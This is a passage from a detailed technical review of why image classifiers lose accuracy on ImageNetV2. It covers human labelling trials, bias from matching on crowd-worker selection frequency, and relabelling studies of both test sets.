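FixRes has a wider margin because it made more errors on the new images. Its drop lies between about 3.6 and 8.2 points, well clear of the human range. (In the paper, the confidence intervals for ImageNetV2 are 0.3 to 0.4 points too high for the accuracies beside them, but this applies to people and models alike and is too small to matter here.)

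People's errors increased proportionally less than those of FixRes, so people didn't lose fewer points only because they made few errors to begin with. FixRes made 2.3 times as many errors per image on ImageNetV2 as on the original set, while the average person made about 1.1 times as many. Even at the upper end of the margin, the human figure would be only about 1.4.

### Dogs and objects

The images that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Of the 10 images that all five people missed, nine show dogs and one shows a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, and 19 of these show objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images are in both groups, and both show dogs.

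This could be a problem for the comparison. If many human errors come from not knowing dog breeds, they might hide a change in how hard the images are to see and recognise. Shankar and colleagues therefore also scored the images without the 118 dog classes, and then only the images from the 590 classes of objects, leaving out all animals and other organisms. They did the same for images that people labelled quickly. The resulting accuracy drops, in points, were:

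| Labeler or model | Without dogs | Objects only | Quick images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Human B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Human C | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Human D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Human E | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| FixRes | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Leaving out the 118 dog classes raised the average person's accuracy by 1.9 points on the original images and 1.8 on the new ones. To check that this was not due to chance, the researchers left out 118 classes at random, 1,000 times, and never saw as large a change. Dogs therefore account for an unusually large share of human errors, but they lower accuracy about equally on both sets, so they aren't the reason people show no large drop on the new images.

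For objects alone, people scored between 97.0 and 99.1% on the original images and between 96.7 and 99.8% on the new ones, where Human C made only one error to score 99.8%. FixRes fell from 95.0% on the original images to 89.1% on the new ones.

Human E's loss of 1.8 points on objects is the largest human drop in the table. It is slightly outside the margin of error for one person on this subset, but one such result among fifteen human figures is not surprising. A more important limitation is that people made so few errors on objects that their error rate could almost have doubled without the trial detecting it. The results on this subset are therefore better evidence against a loss of 5 or 6 points than against a proportional rise in errors like that of FixRes.

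### What the labelling times add

Accuracy may not reflect all of the difficulty, because people can spend longer on a hard image and still get it right, while the models do the same amount of computation for every image. If the new images took people more effort, the time they spent might show it even though their scores did not.

Shankar and colleagues counted an image as quick if the median time across the five labelers was at most 60 seconds. By this measure, 756 original images (77%) and 714 new ones (73%) were quick. The 4-point difference is at the edge of what chance would produce (the margin of error is 3.8 points), but it hints that ImageNetV2 contains slightly more images that take people effort to label.

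The published figures also allow an estimate for the slow images, which took more than a minute. Suppose a share q of the images is quick, and accuracy is A on all images and F on the quick ones. Accuracy on the slow images is then (A − qF)/(1 − q). For the average person and for FixRes, this gives:

| | Quick, original (%) | Quick, new (%) | Slow, original (%) | Slow, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
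| Average person | 98.8 | 98.5 | 83 | 84 |
| FixRes | 96.2 | 92.3 | 93 | 82 |

FixRes was about 10 points more accurate than the average person on slow images from the original set, perhaps because many of these images show animals that people struggle to tell apart. It lost this lead on slow images from ImageNetV2, where its accuracy was about 11 points lower. The margin of error on that drop is nearly 6 points, because the two sets have only 226 and 264 slow images. People did about equally well on the slow images from both sets.

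People were about 15 points less accurate on slow images than on quick ones, so ImageNetV2's 4-point larger share of slow images would by itself lower their accuracy by about 0.6 points. That is about the size of the whole average human drop. ImageNetV2 may therefore really be slightly harder for people, mainly because it has a few more images that take them a long time. But the same change in the mix would account for only about 0.3 points of FixRes's 5.9-point drop.

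The quick images are the better test of brittleness because people found them easy in both sets, judging by time and accuracy. FixRes lost 3.9 points on them, about two-thirds of its overall drop, and its error rate doubled from 3.8 to 7.7%. The remaining third is harder to interpret because it comes largely from images that people also found demanding, even if they eventually labelled the new ones as accurately as the old. A trial that showed each image for only a second or two would test whether people keep their accuracy without the extra time.

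### Labelers who were also authors

The most obvious weakness of the trial is the choice of labelers. All five were among the six people who wrote the paper, and four of those six had also written the ImageNetV2 paper, so at least three labelers had helped to create that test set. They had reason to hope that people would score equally on both test sets, since that would support their claim that the models were at fault. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform in chemistry and biology, requires researchers to report how many people were behind a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Shankar and colleagues disclose all of this and explain that it was difficult to find outsiders willing to learn 1,000 classes and then label thousands of images.

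Shuffling the images was the main protection against participants deliberately making the two scores match. To do so, they would have had to know which set each image came from, then try harder on the new images or less hard on the old ones. D and E had never seen the images before, so they had little basis for telling the sets apart.

This protection is weaker for A, B and C, because they had seen every test image and its labels during the first phase. Six months is long enough to forget most of 40,683 images, but perhaps not the strangest ones. They had reviewed both sets, though, so anything they remembered should have helped them on both. The results show no clear sign of an advantage. D lost 0.9 points and E lost 0.7, while A, B and C lost 0.4 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. E was also the most accurate of the five on the original images. D and E alone had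 an average drop of 0.8 points, with a margin of about 1.6, still below the lowest plausible drop for FixRes.

If anything, the training should have made the labelers' accuracy drop more on the new images. They practiced on images from the original test set and used reference images from the original training set, so they had more experience with the old images than with the new ones.

### Labelers who corrected the answer key

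The labelers also made the final decision on which answers were correct, including their own. Human and model answers were mixed together without showing their source, which makes deliberate favouritism difficult, but the labelers could still share mistaken opinions. If all five wrongly believed that a dog was a Norwich terrier, they would probably give that answer in the test and then approve it in the review. Such shared mistakes would raise human accuracy and might make people look better than models. They would hide a drop in human accuracy only if they were more common on ImageNetV2 than on the original images.

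A later review suggests that the key gave the people fair scores on the original images. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had five experts examine every apparent error that a large new network made on the 20,000 relabelled original images. The experts judged that 44% of these were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. Rescoring Human E with the improved key raised the result only from 97.3% to 97.4%. The first key was therefore much less complete for a new model than for the people whose answers its reviewers had already considered.

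For ImageNetV2, the same experts reviewed a sample of 100 of the network's apparent errors and overturned 47. The rate for the original images was 44%, and the difference is not statistically significant. The answer key seems to have had similar gaps in both sets, which fits Volkov and colleagues' view that the structural problems of ImageNet's labels carry over to ImageNetV2 at a similar rate. However, Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the human answers only on the original images, and Rebecca Roelofs took part in both projects. A completely independent review of the human answers on ImageNetV2 would be stronger evidence.

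Their results also change the ranking of people and models. On the 1,000 original images from the human trial, the network scored 97.8% and a second new model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%. Both beat Human E, who scored 97.4%. Human E was slightly ahead only on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups. Shankar and colleagues' statement that the best models were only on a par with their best labeler is therefore out of date for the original set. Their finding about the human drop does not depend on that ranking, because it compares each person's accuracy on the two sets.

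### People without training

The five labelers in the trial had more preparation and time than a typical person would. They had spent weeks learning ImageNet's classes, had a long guide beside them, and could study an image for as long as they needed. These conditions suit a test of whether the new images contain enough information for someone who knows the classes to label them correctly. The new images contain enough information about as often as the old ones do.

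Shankar and colleagues leave to future work whether untrained people would also keep their accuracy on ImageNetV2. They expect such people to score lower overall, and the 2015 experiment supports this, since the annotator with less practice made more than twice as many errors. Untrained people could score lower on both sets without doing worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. But they might depend more on a clear view or a typical example of the object, and if ImageNetV2 has fewer of these, they could lose accuracy where the five experts did not.

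## Crowd workers' judgements of the old and new ImageNet images

Five trained people found ImageNetV2 about as easy as the original images, but a much larger group of untrained people seems to disagree. When 40 crowd workers judge each image, they accept the official label less often on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. This acceptance rate is called the selection frequency, and Recht and colleagues had used it to match the two sets. A later team argued that most of the accuracy drop comes from that matching method.

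### The three versions of ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues built two other versions from the same pool of Flickr candidates as MatchedFrequency, the standard version. For Threshold0.7, they sampled ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and for TopImages, they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
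|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over all the models, compared with the original test set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. PNASNet, for example, scored 83.9% on TopImages, 1 point more than on the original images. Average top-1 accuracy differs by up to 14 points between the versions, which is about the same as the range among nearly all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

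Within each test set, models also scored higher on images that more workers had ticked. On MatchedFrequency images ticked by 40 to 60% of workers, models scored about 20 points lower than on MatchedFrequency as a whole. On original images in the same band, they scored 10 to 15 points lower than on the whole original set.

But two results don't fit the idea that equal selection frequencies mean equally hard images. Threshold0.7 has a much higher average selection frequency than the original set, 0.85 against 0.71, yet models do 3.2 points worse on it. And when Recht and colleagues compared old and new images from the same frequency band, models did worse on the new ones in every band, by about 20 points in the middle bands and 5 to 10 in the lowest and highest. Either the new images are harder for models in a way that workers don't notice, or the same measured frequency means different things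 in the two sets.

### How matching on noisy readings lets in harder images

Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, most of them at MIT, argued for the second possibility in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They distinguish an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it, from the share observed in a small group of workers. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers per image, and with ten workers, an image with a true frequency of 0.6 gets eight or more ticks about one time in six. Observed shares are as likely to be too high as too low on average, but this noise causes problems when someone uses them to choose images.

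Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains ordinary coins, and someone flips every coin ten times. About one ordinary coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. If the person picks out these coins to match the first pile, the two groups will have identical records, and only more flips would reveal the difference.

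The original ImageNet images had already passed the original team's filter, so their true frequencies were mostly high. The new Flickr candidates had not been filtered this way, and many were poor. If a candidate and an original image both get seven ticks out of ten, the candidate's score is more likely to be due to luck.

A small example from the paper quantifies this. Suppose an image's true selection frequency, s, has density 6s(1 − s) among the Flickr candidates and 12s²(1 − s) among the original images. These are the Beta(2,2) and Beta(3,2) distributions, with averages of 0.5 and 0.6. After seven ticks out of ten, the expected true frequency is 9/14, or 0.643, for a candidate and 10/15, or 0.667, for an original image.

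Someone who knew every true frequency could turn the pool of candidates into a perfect match by accepting each one with a probability proportional to

12s²(1 − s) / 6s(1 − s) = 2s.

In practice, the researcher knows only k, the number of ticks out of ten. The best available substitute for 2s is the share of original images with k ticks divided by the share of candidates with k ticks, which works out at (k + 2)/7. A candidate with true frequency s gets 10s ticks on average, so its average weight is

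(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) × 2s + (4/14) × 1.

The weight 2s would reproduce the original distribution, and a constant weight of 1 would leave the pool unfiltered. The new test set is therefore a mixture, with 10/14 of its images distributed like the original ones and 4/14 distributed like the raw candidates. Its average true frequency is

(10/14) × 0.6 + (4/14) × 0.5 ≈ 0.571,

instead of the intended 0.6. A poor candidate with s = 0.2 should have a weight of 0.4 and gets 0.57, while a good one with s = 0.9 should have 1.8 and gets only 1.57.

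If n workers judge each image, candidates follow Beta(α, β) and original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), the two shares are n/(n + α + β) and (α + β)/(n + α + β). In the example, the average would be 0.556 with five workers and 0.591 with 40. Adding workers shrinks the bias, but no finite number removes it. The readings in the new set would still average exactly 0.6, so its builders would see a perfect match.

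The real distributions are less tidy than these two curves. The example shows the direction of the error, but finding its size requires measurement.

### New readings from 40 workers per image

Engstrom and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 again. Each grid of 48 images contained ten original ImageNet images of a class, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr images found with the same searches, and six images of other classes as a check on the workers. Forty workers judged each image.

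On average, workers selected original images 85.2% of the time and ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, with a margin of 0.1 points on each figure. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. ImageNetV2 went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind, as the argument about noisy readings predicts.

Both figures are much higher than before, probably because the workers were more careful. The new task accepted only workers with a 95% approval rate on previous work, and it paid about twice as much per grid. In an earlier study that Engstrom and colleagues cite, 2.6% of workers with that approval rate failed an attention test, compared with 33.9% of workers recruited without that requirement. The team also shuffled the images for each worker and prevented anyone from judging the same image twice, which had happened in the 2019 data. The new grids also held more good images, which may have made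 workers more willing to tick images.

Workers couldn't tell which set an image came from, so Engstrom and colleagues expect these changes to have affected both sets alike. Discarding the work of careless participants widened the gap only from 4.5 to 4.6 points. Still, a different group of workers might have had different standards, so the team looked for the same bias in the 2019 data.

### Signs of the bias in the original data

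If noise is the cause, using fewer workers per image should make the new images harder. Engstrom and colleagues used the 2019 judgements to reweight the Flickr candidates to match the original set's readings, with between five and ten workers per image. Models scored 14.0 points lower on the reweighted candidates than on the original images when five workers were used, and about 12 points lower with ten, and the gap was still shrinking as workers were added.

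They also repeated the matching using five workers' judgements per image and set the other workers' judgements aside. The new sample's average selection frequency was 0.71 according to the five workers, the same as the original set's, but 0.69 according to the others. The first figure was too high because those same judgements had been used to choose the images.

In the most telling test, the team first filtered the pool, keeping only candidates that at least two of four held-out workers had ticked, then matched on the readings of five other workers. If matching worked as intended, the starting pool would make no difference. The sample's average readings hardly changed, but model accuracy rose by about 3 points from 62%. The people, the task and the images all came from the 2019 collection, so the rise can't be due to the new recruitment rules.

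The held-out gap of 2 points is less than half the 4.5 points in the new measurements. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average is a poor measure of the effect on accuracy. If half the workers had ticked nothing, the gap between the averages would be half as large, even though the images would be the same.

The 2019 data contain too few judgements per image for a full correction, but they allow a rough check on the size of the bias. Models scored 20.8 points lower on the unmatched candidates than on the original images, and matching with ten workers removed 8.6 of those points. In the new data, the same procedure removed 4.4 points of an 11.7-point gap, and the full correction, explained below, removes 8.1, about twice as much. If that ratio also held for the 2019 data, the full correction would remove around 16 points and leave a gap of 4 or 5.

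### Correcting the accuracy drop

The correction answers a hypothetical question: how well would models do on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original set? Let g(s) be a model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p(s) the distribution of s among original images. The adjusted accuracy is

∫ g(s) p(s) ds.

The part of a model's accuracy drop associated with selection frequency is its adjusted accuracy minus its actual accuracy on ImageNetV2. The rest of the drop, its accuracy on the original images minus its adjusted accuracy, remains unexplained.

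Nobody can observe true frequencies, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the adjusted accuracy in several ways:

| Method | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Treat the 40-worker readings as exact | 5.7 |
| Extrapolate to an unlimited number of workers | 4.6 |
| Fit a model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The simplest estimate comes from grouping the new images by how many of the 40 workers ticked them, then weighting the groups to match the original set. This is the same kind of matching that caused the problem, so it still corrects too little, but the bias is smaller with 40 workers than with ten.

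The next estimate uses the jackknife, which compares the result from all 40 workers with the results after leaving out one worker at a time, and uses the difference to project the estimate for unlimited workers. This projection assumes that the error is inversely proportional to the number of workers. In the data, the adjusted accuracy rose slightly faster than that assumption implies, so the jackknife estimate is probably also too low.

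For the last estimate, the team modelled the true frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions and chose the mixture most likely to produce the observed ticks. They then fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against true frequency and calculated the integral. The result hardly changed when they used as few as 24 workers per image or as many as nine beta distributions.

By this estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70% of the drop. The correction also reduces the slope of the line across models from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so all models lose about the same number of points. Models that improve on the original set still improve on the new one, but repeated use of the original test set could explain part of the remaining 3.6 points if it affects all models equally.

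A 4.5-point difference in selection frequency can account for 8.1 points of accuracy only if models' accuracy rises nearly twice as fast as selection frequency over the range where the two sets differ. The modelling doesn't fully explain this steep rise, because the plain 40-worker readings account for 6.0 points.

The other 2.1 points are less certain because they depend on the shape of the fitted curves, especially for images that nearly everyone ticks. The selection frequencies of these images are hard to estimate even with 40 workers. An image with a true frequency of 0.97 gets all 40 ticks about 30% of the time, and then can't be distinguished from one with a true frequency of 1. A cautious reading is that between half and three-quarters of the drop is associated with selection frequency.

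### What the correction leaves out

Engstrom and colleagues name two sources of bias that their model omits, and both suggest that the correction is too small. Some workers select images more readily than others, regardless of the image, which adds noise beyond the kind they modelled. Workers' standards may also have changed between the original collection and 2018. The original images had to satisfy the first group of workers to be included in ImageNet, and the matching then used the 2018 workers' judgements of them. The new images had to satisfy only the 2018 workers. If the two groups looked for slightly different things, the original images would be better by both standards.

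The correction could also be too large because it pools all 1,000 classes, whereas Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies within each class. Giving more weight to images with high selection frequencies also gives more weight to classes that workers recognise easily, such as African elephants. If models find these classes easy too, some of the 8.1 points reflect a different mix of classes instead of clearer images within each class. Correcting each class separately would avoid this, but the result would be very noisy because each class has only ten new images.

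Selection frequency also overlaps with other explanations for the accuracy drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a larger share of images with several correct labels. Workers might select an image less often for any one label if it shows many objects, so the parts of the drop attributed to selection frequency and to multiple labels cannot simply be added.

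### Confirming a label and choosing one

By the crowd workers' measure, then, people do find ImageNetV2 harder. Yet the trained labelers in the human trial lost only about half a point. The two groups were doing very different things:

| | Crowd workers | Trained labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this image contain the named class? | Which of the 1,000 classes is this? |
| Preparation | A definition and a Wikipedia link | Weeks of practice and a written guide |
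| Time per image | About 1 to 2 seconds | 26 seconds (median) |
| Counts as a success | A tick for the official label | Any label that reviewers judged correct |

The workers' time is an estimate from their pay. Engstrom and colleagues paid 20 cents for a grid of 48 images and calculated that this came to about $12 an hour, which implies a minute per grid. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 23 cents and at least $9 an hour, which implies up to a minute and a half.)

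In some respects, confirming a label is easier than choosing one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that workers see a single class name and don't know the alternatives. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who is asked about one is likely to tick a picture of another. A tick therefore doesn't show that the worker could have named the breed.

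Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 original images and collected about 14 possible labels for each, drawn from the official label and the five best guesses of each of ten models. They asked workers about each label separately. Even when an image showed only one object, workers as a group often accepted several labels that couldn't all be true. Workers were also largely unable to tell the models' answers from the official labels.

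In other respects, the workers' task is harder than a trained labeler's. They have a second or two to find an object that may be small or half hidden, while a trained labeler has time to search the picture and look things up. Workers may also misunderstand the class name, as many did with "nail". A worker may leave an image unticked because it is unclear, because they don't know the class, or because they are in a hurry. Wrong labels are a less likely reason on ImageNetV2, because Recht and colleagues had checked every image's label by eye.

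Selection frequency thus measures how readily untrained people accept a label at a glance, and it could fall while people with knowledge and time stay nearly as accurate. The labelers spent over a minute on slightly more of the ImageNetV2 images than of the original ones, which is weak evidence of this.

### How large the disagreement is

The two results are also closer than they look. Workers did not tick the original images 14.8% of the time and the new ones 19.3% of the time, which is 1.3 times as often. Trained labelers made errors on 4.8% of the original images. If their error rate had also risen by a factor of 1.3, they would have lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the trial's margin of −0.8 to 1.8.

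A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration allows a second comparison. In this model, each image has a difficulty and each observer has a skill a. Difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An observer gets an image of difficulty t right with probability Φ(a − t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The observer's accuracy on the whole set is then

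Φ((a − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

If every image becomes harder by the same amount, μ rises and σ stays the same. Every observer's accuracy then moves down by the same distance once it is converted with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ. This makes it possible to compare observers who start at different levels:

| Observer | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Shift on the Φ⁻¹ scale | The same shift for a person at 95.2% (points lost) |
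|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (ticks) | 85.2 | 80.7 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 (multi-label accuracy) | 84.2 | 75.7 | 0.31 | 3.9 |

A loss of 3.9 points is far outside the trial's margin, so the trial is precise enough to show that the new images didn't affect trained people as they did ResNet-50. But a loss in line with the crowd workers' judgements, 2.1 points, is only just outside the margin, so the trial can barely distinguish it from no loss.

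These comparisons are rough, because not ticking an image isn't the same as making an error. A worker who ticked every image would have a selection rate of 100% without recognising anything. But the comparisons suggest that the results for the two groups of people hardly conflict, and that both groups differ more from the models than from each other.

### What adjusting for selection frequency removes

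If selection frequency measures human difficulty, the correction means that roughly 70% of the drop comes from images that are harder for people too. Engstrom and colleagues lean towards this view, describing selection frequency as capturing how "easy" an image is for people to classify. There is good reason for this view, because the workers saw only photographs and class names, so no model influenced their judgements. Also, in the random samples shown in the paper, images that every worker selected are clear examples of their class, while some that nobody selected seem to have the wrong label.

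But the correction only shows that models lose accuracy on the kinds of images that workers are less willing to tick. It doesn't show that models lose accuracy for the same reason, or that the loss is one that a person would share. Suppose that every image is either a typical view of its class or an unusual one, and that unusual views make up 30% of the original set and 42% of the new one. The following figures are invented:

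| | Typical views (%) | Unusual views (%) | Original set (%) | New set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who tick | 98 | 60 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 4.6 |
| Model accuracy | 95 | 35 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| Trained people's accuracy | 96 | 93 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 0.4 |

Here, adjusting for selection frequency would statistically explain the model's entire drop in accuracy, because it would restore the original share of unusual views. But the model is still brittle, because it fails on most of the unusual views, while trained people recognise them almost as well as the typical ones.

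The example roughly resembles the real results, with a moderate fall in ticks, a larger fall in model accuracy and almost no change for trained people. It doesn't prove that unusual views are the cause. Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, unusual poses and photographic filters may matter, but selection frequency alone doesn't show which of them do. The 8.1 points are therefore not an estimate of intrinsic difficulty, and brittleness could account for more than the remaining 3.6.

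Engstrom and colleagues have 40 judgements for every ImageNetV2 image, and the five trained labelers classified 1,000 of those images. Comparing the two could help show what selection frequency measures. If the labelers' errors are concentrated on images that few workers ticked, selection frequency tracks a difficulty that even experts share. If they make few errors on such images, the correction mostly removes a difficulty that affects hurried workers and models but not people who take their time.

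### Whether human accuracy was high by construction

Another doubt about the human trial is that people's high accuracy may partly reflect how the images were chosen. Crowd workers filtered the images when the test sets were built, and they were unlikely to pass a photograph that people couldn't recognise.

This filter was looser than it sounds. The matching deliberately admitted some images with low selection frequencies, and in the new measurements workers still did not select ImageNetV2 images about a fifth of the time. Workers' approval of a label shown on its own also doesn't guarantee that anyone could pick it from the full list. For a breed of terrier, the label effectively comes from the search that found the photograph, and workers are poor at catching mistakes. Trained people made many of their errors on dogs, where the filter helped them least. The objection is stronger for everyday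 objects, because agreeing that a picture shows a teapot is close to recognising one. Trained people also came closest to a perfect score on these classes.

A large drop on the new set would have been visible despite high accuracy on the original set. A shift like ResNet-50's would have lowered a person's score of 95.2% by 3.9 points. The filter alone could produce equal scores only if it had a stronger effect on the new images than on the old ones.

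Recht and colleagues' final review may have made the new images easier for people to classify, because it removed images that were unclear, blurry, severely occluded or heavily edited, or that showed only a small target object. If the review helped trained people as well as models, people's accuracy would have dropped by more on the unreviewed version than the half point it dropped in the trial.

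Both steps relied on human judgement to make the two sets alike, so they would tend to remove differences that people notice and leave differences that affect only models. Even if the raw Flickr candidates had been harder for people and models to the same degree, the matching would have narrowed the gap more for people than for models. The human trial is therefore weak evidence of how well people would classify a new collection that nobody had matched or reviewed.

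The models' loss is still real, because every model in the trial scores 5 points or more lower on the new photographs, even when the two sets look about equally clear to careful people. But the procedure favours people in the comparison. A fairer test of who copes better with new images would also involve choosing new images on which models do as well as on the original ones, and checking whether people lose accuracy on them.

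## Relabelling studies and the share of the drop due to labels

Some of the models' accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from scoring their answers against a single official label, which may be incomplete or wrong. Several groups have relabelled ImageNet images to correct for this, but most did not relabel ImageNetV2. Only one group relabelled all of ImageNetV2. It attributes most of the drop to labels, but its method exaggerates their share.

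### When extra labels widen the drop

Marking valid answers wrong lowers top-1 accuracy on both test sets, so it doesn't create a drop by itself. It widens the drop only if ImageNetV2 has more images with several valid labels, or if models pick the official label from among the valid ones less often there.

Let v be the share of images for which a model gives a valid answer, m the share with several valid labels, and r the share of its valid answers on those images that match the official label. If every official label is valid, then

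top-1 accuracy = v(1 − m(1 − r)).

In this invented example, the model gives a valid answer for 90% of images in every set:

| Test set | Images with several labels (%) | Valid answers on them that match (%) | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 50 | 76.5 | |
| New, same mix | 30 | 50 | 76.5 | 0 |
| New, more such images | 40 | 50 | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| New, official label less prominent | 30 | 40 | 73.8 | 2.7 |

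Multi-label accuracy would be 90% throughout.

Label problems caused by duplicate classes should lower a model's accuracy by about the same amount on both test sets, because each class makes up a thousandth of the images in each set. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

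### New labels for the original images

Beyer and colleagues made new labels for the original images, called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They collected possible labels from 19 models, then used 256 images labelled by five experts to find a group of six models whose suggestions still covered 97% of the valid labels. If the models all agreed with the official label, the team kept it without human review. Five crowd workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 images, seeing up to eight suggested labels at once and answering "yes" only if they were 95% sure.

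The final key has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. About 16% of the remaining images have more than one label.

The newer models seemed to have made less progress when scored on the ReaL labels. Each additional point of top-1 accuracy on the official labels came with 0.86 points on the ReaL labels in the older half of the models, but only 0.51 in the newer half. Part of the reason is that models learn which of several valid labels is likely to be the official one. For example, images labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that chose among the valid labels at random would match the official label on about 30% of these images, but two of the strongest models matched it on 71%.

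Labels could therefore contribute to the drop if ImageNetV2's official labels follow slightly different patterns from ImageNet's. Models would then predict the official label less often, even if they named a valid object just as often. Beyer and colleagues didn't relabel ImageNetV2, so their work cannot show whether this happens.

Tsipras and colleagues also labelled only original images. They found several objects in about 20% of them, which can lower a model's accuracy by about 10%, according to VentureBeat's *MIT researchers find systematic shortcomings in ImageNet data set*. If that means 10 percentage points on the affected images, even doubling their share to 40% would lower overall accuracy by only about 2 points.

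### A strong model's errors on both sets

Vasudevan and colleagues checked only a sample of one model's errors on ImageNetV2. Their expert panel reviewed 100 of the model's more than 900 apparent errors and overturned 47, close to the 44% it overturned for the original images.

The remaining errors were also similar on the two test sets. Confusions between similar classes, such as two dog breeds, made up 64% of them on the original images and 66% on ImageNetV2. The panel rated 41% and 42%, respectively, as "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. The ImageNetV2 figures come from only 53 images, but there is no sign in them that the new images cause a different kind of failure.

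Faulty scoring can exaggerate the drop in percentage points even when it accounts for a similar share of the apparent errors on both test sets. Suppose a new model appears to make errors on 4% of the original images and 9% of the new ones. If 44% of the apparent errors on the original images and 47% of those on the new images are actually correct answers, the error rates fall to 2.2% and 4.8%, and the drop shrinks from 5 points to about 2.5. The model still makes errors about twice as often on the new images. This matters less for the 72 models in the human trial, because the reviewers had already considered those models' answers when they wrote the answer key.

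### A new answer key for ImageNetV2

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is the only study to relabel all 10,000 ImageNetV2 images. EVA-02, a strong network, proposed the 20 most likely labels for each image. Annotators saw these labels in groups of five, with ten example photographs per label, and ticked every label that applied.

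Fourteen people took part in this stage, two per image. If the two chose different labels or left out the official one, the image went to a second stage. Five more experienced annotators then divided these 6,425 images among themselves and corrected the labels.

In the final key, 50.8% of the images have one label, 23.9% have two and 24.0% have more than two. The annotators found no valid label for the other 1.3%. Models' top-1 accuracy was lower on images with more labels, as one would expect if the models often named a valid object other than the one in the official label.

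*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, a later paper from the group, uses this key to re-examine the accuracy drop. It scores 315 models on ImageNetV2 with the key and on the original images with ReaL. The two sets of labels give several valid labels to 48% of ImageNetV2 images and 16% of the original images.

The paper compares the two test sets on top-1 accuracy, multi-label accuracy and a new measure, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA), which tests whether a model can find all the valid labels for an image. If an image has three valid labels, ASMA compares the model's top three predictions with those labels. It averages the results among images with the same number of labels, then averages across these groups.

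| Measure | Drop across the 315 models (points) | Models with a drop below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 | None |
| Multi-label accuracy | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| ASMA | 0 to 6 | 4 |

The paper concludes that its results don't support a substantial loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and that models on average do at least as well there as on the original images.

### Two answer keys that are not alike

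The main weakness of this comparison is that the two answer keys come from different procedures. ReaL has about 1.2 labels per image, while the ImageNetV2 key has at least 1.9. ReaL's workers never saw about half of the original images, and each of those counts as having one label. The ImageNetV2 annotators saw 20 suggestions for every image. A key with more labels per image is easier to match, so models would seem to lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2 even if the images in both sets were identical.

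Studies that searched the original images more thoroughly found many more labels:

| Relabelling | Original images with several labels (%) | ImageNetV2 images with several labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 16 | |
| Tsipras and colleagues | about 20 | |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3 | |
| Anzaku and colleagues | | 48 |
| Shankar and colleagues, 1,000 images from each set | 30.0 | 34.4 |

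Only Shankar and colleagues compare the two sets within one project. Their two figures differ by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, while the later paper reports a difference of 32 points. The later paper objects that Shankar and colleagues' samples are small and that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 they used. Neither objection explains why Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled all the original images, found twice as many with several labels as ReaL did.

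A difference of 4.4 points in the share of images with several labels would have only a small effect on the drop in accuracy. If models are 10 points less accurate on these images, as in VentureBeat's account, the drop would grow by about 0.4 points. Data from Shankar and colleagues give a higher estimate. When they switched to multi-label scoring, the median model gained 8.9 points on the original images. If that gain grew in proportion to the share of images with several labels, it would be about 10.2 points on ImageNetV2, which would add 1.3 points to the drop. At the top of the margin of error, the difference would add only about 2.5 points.

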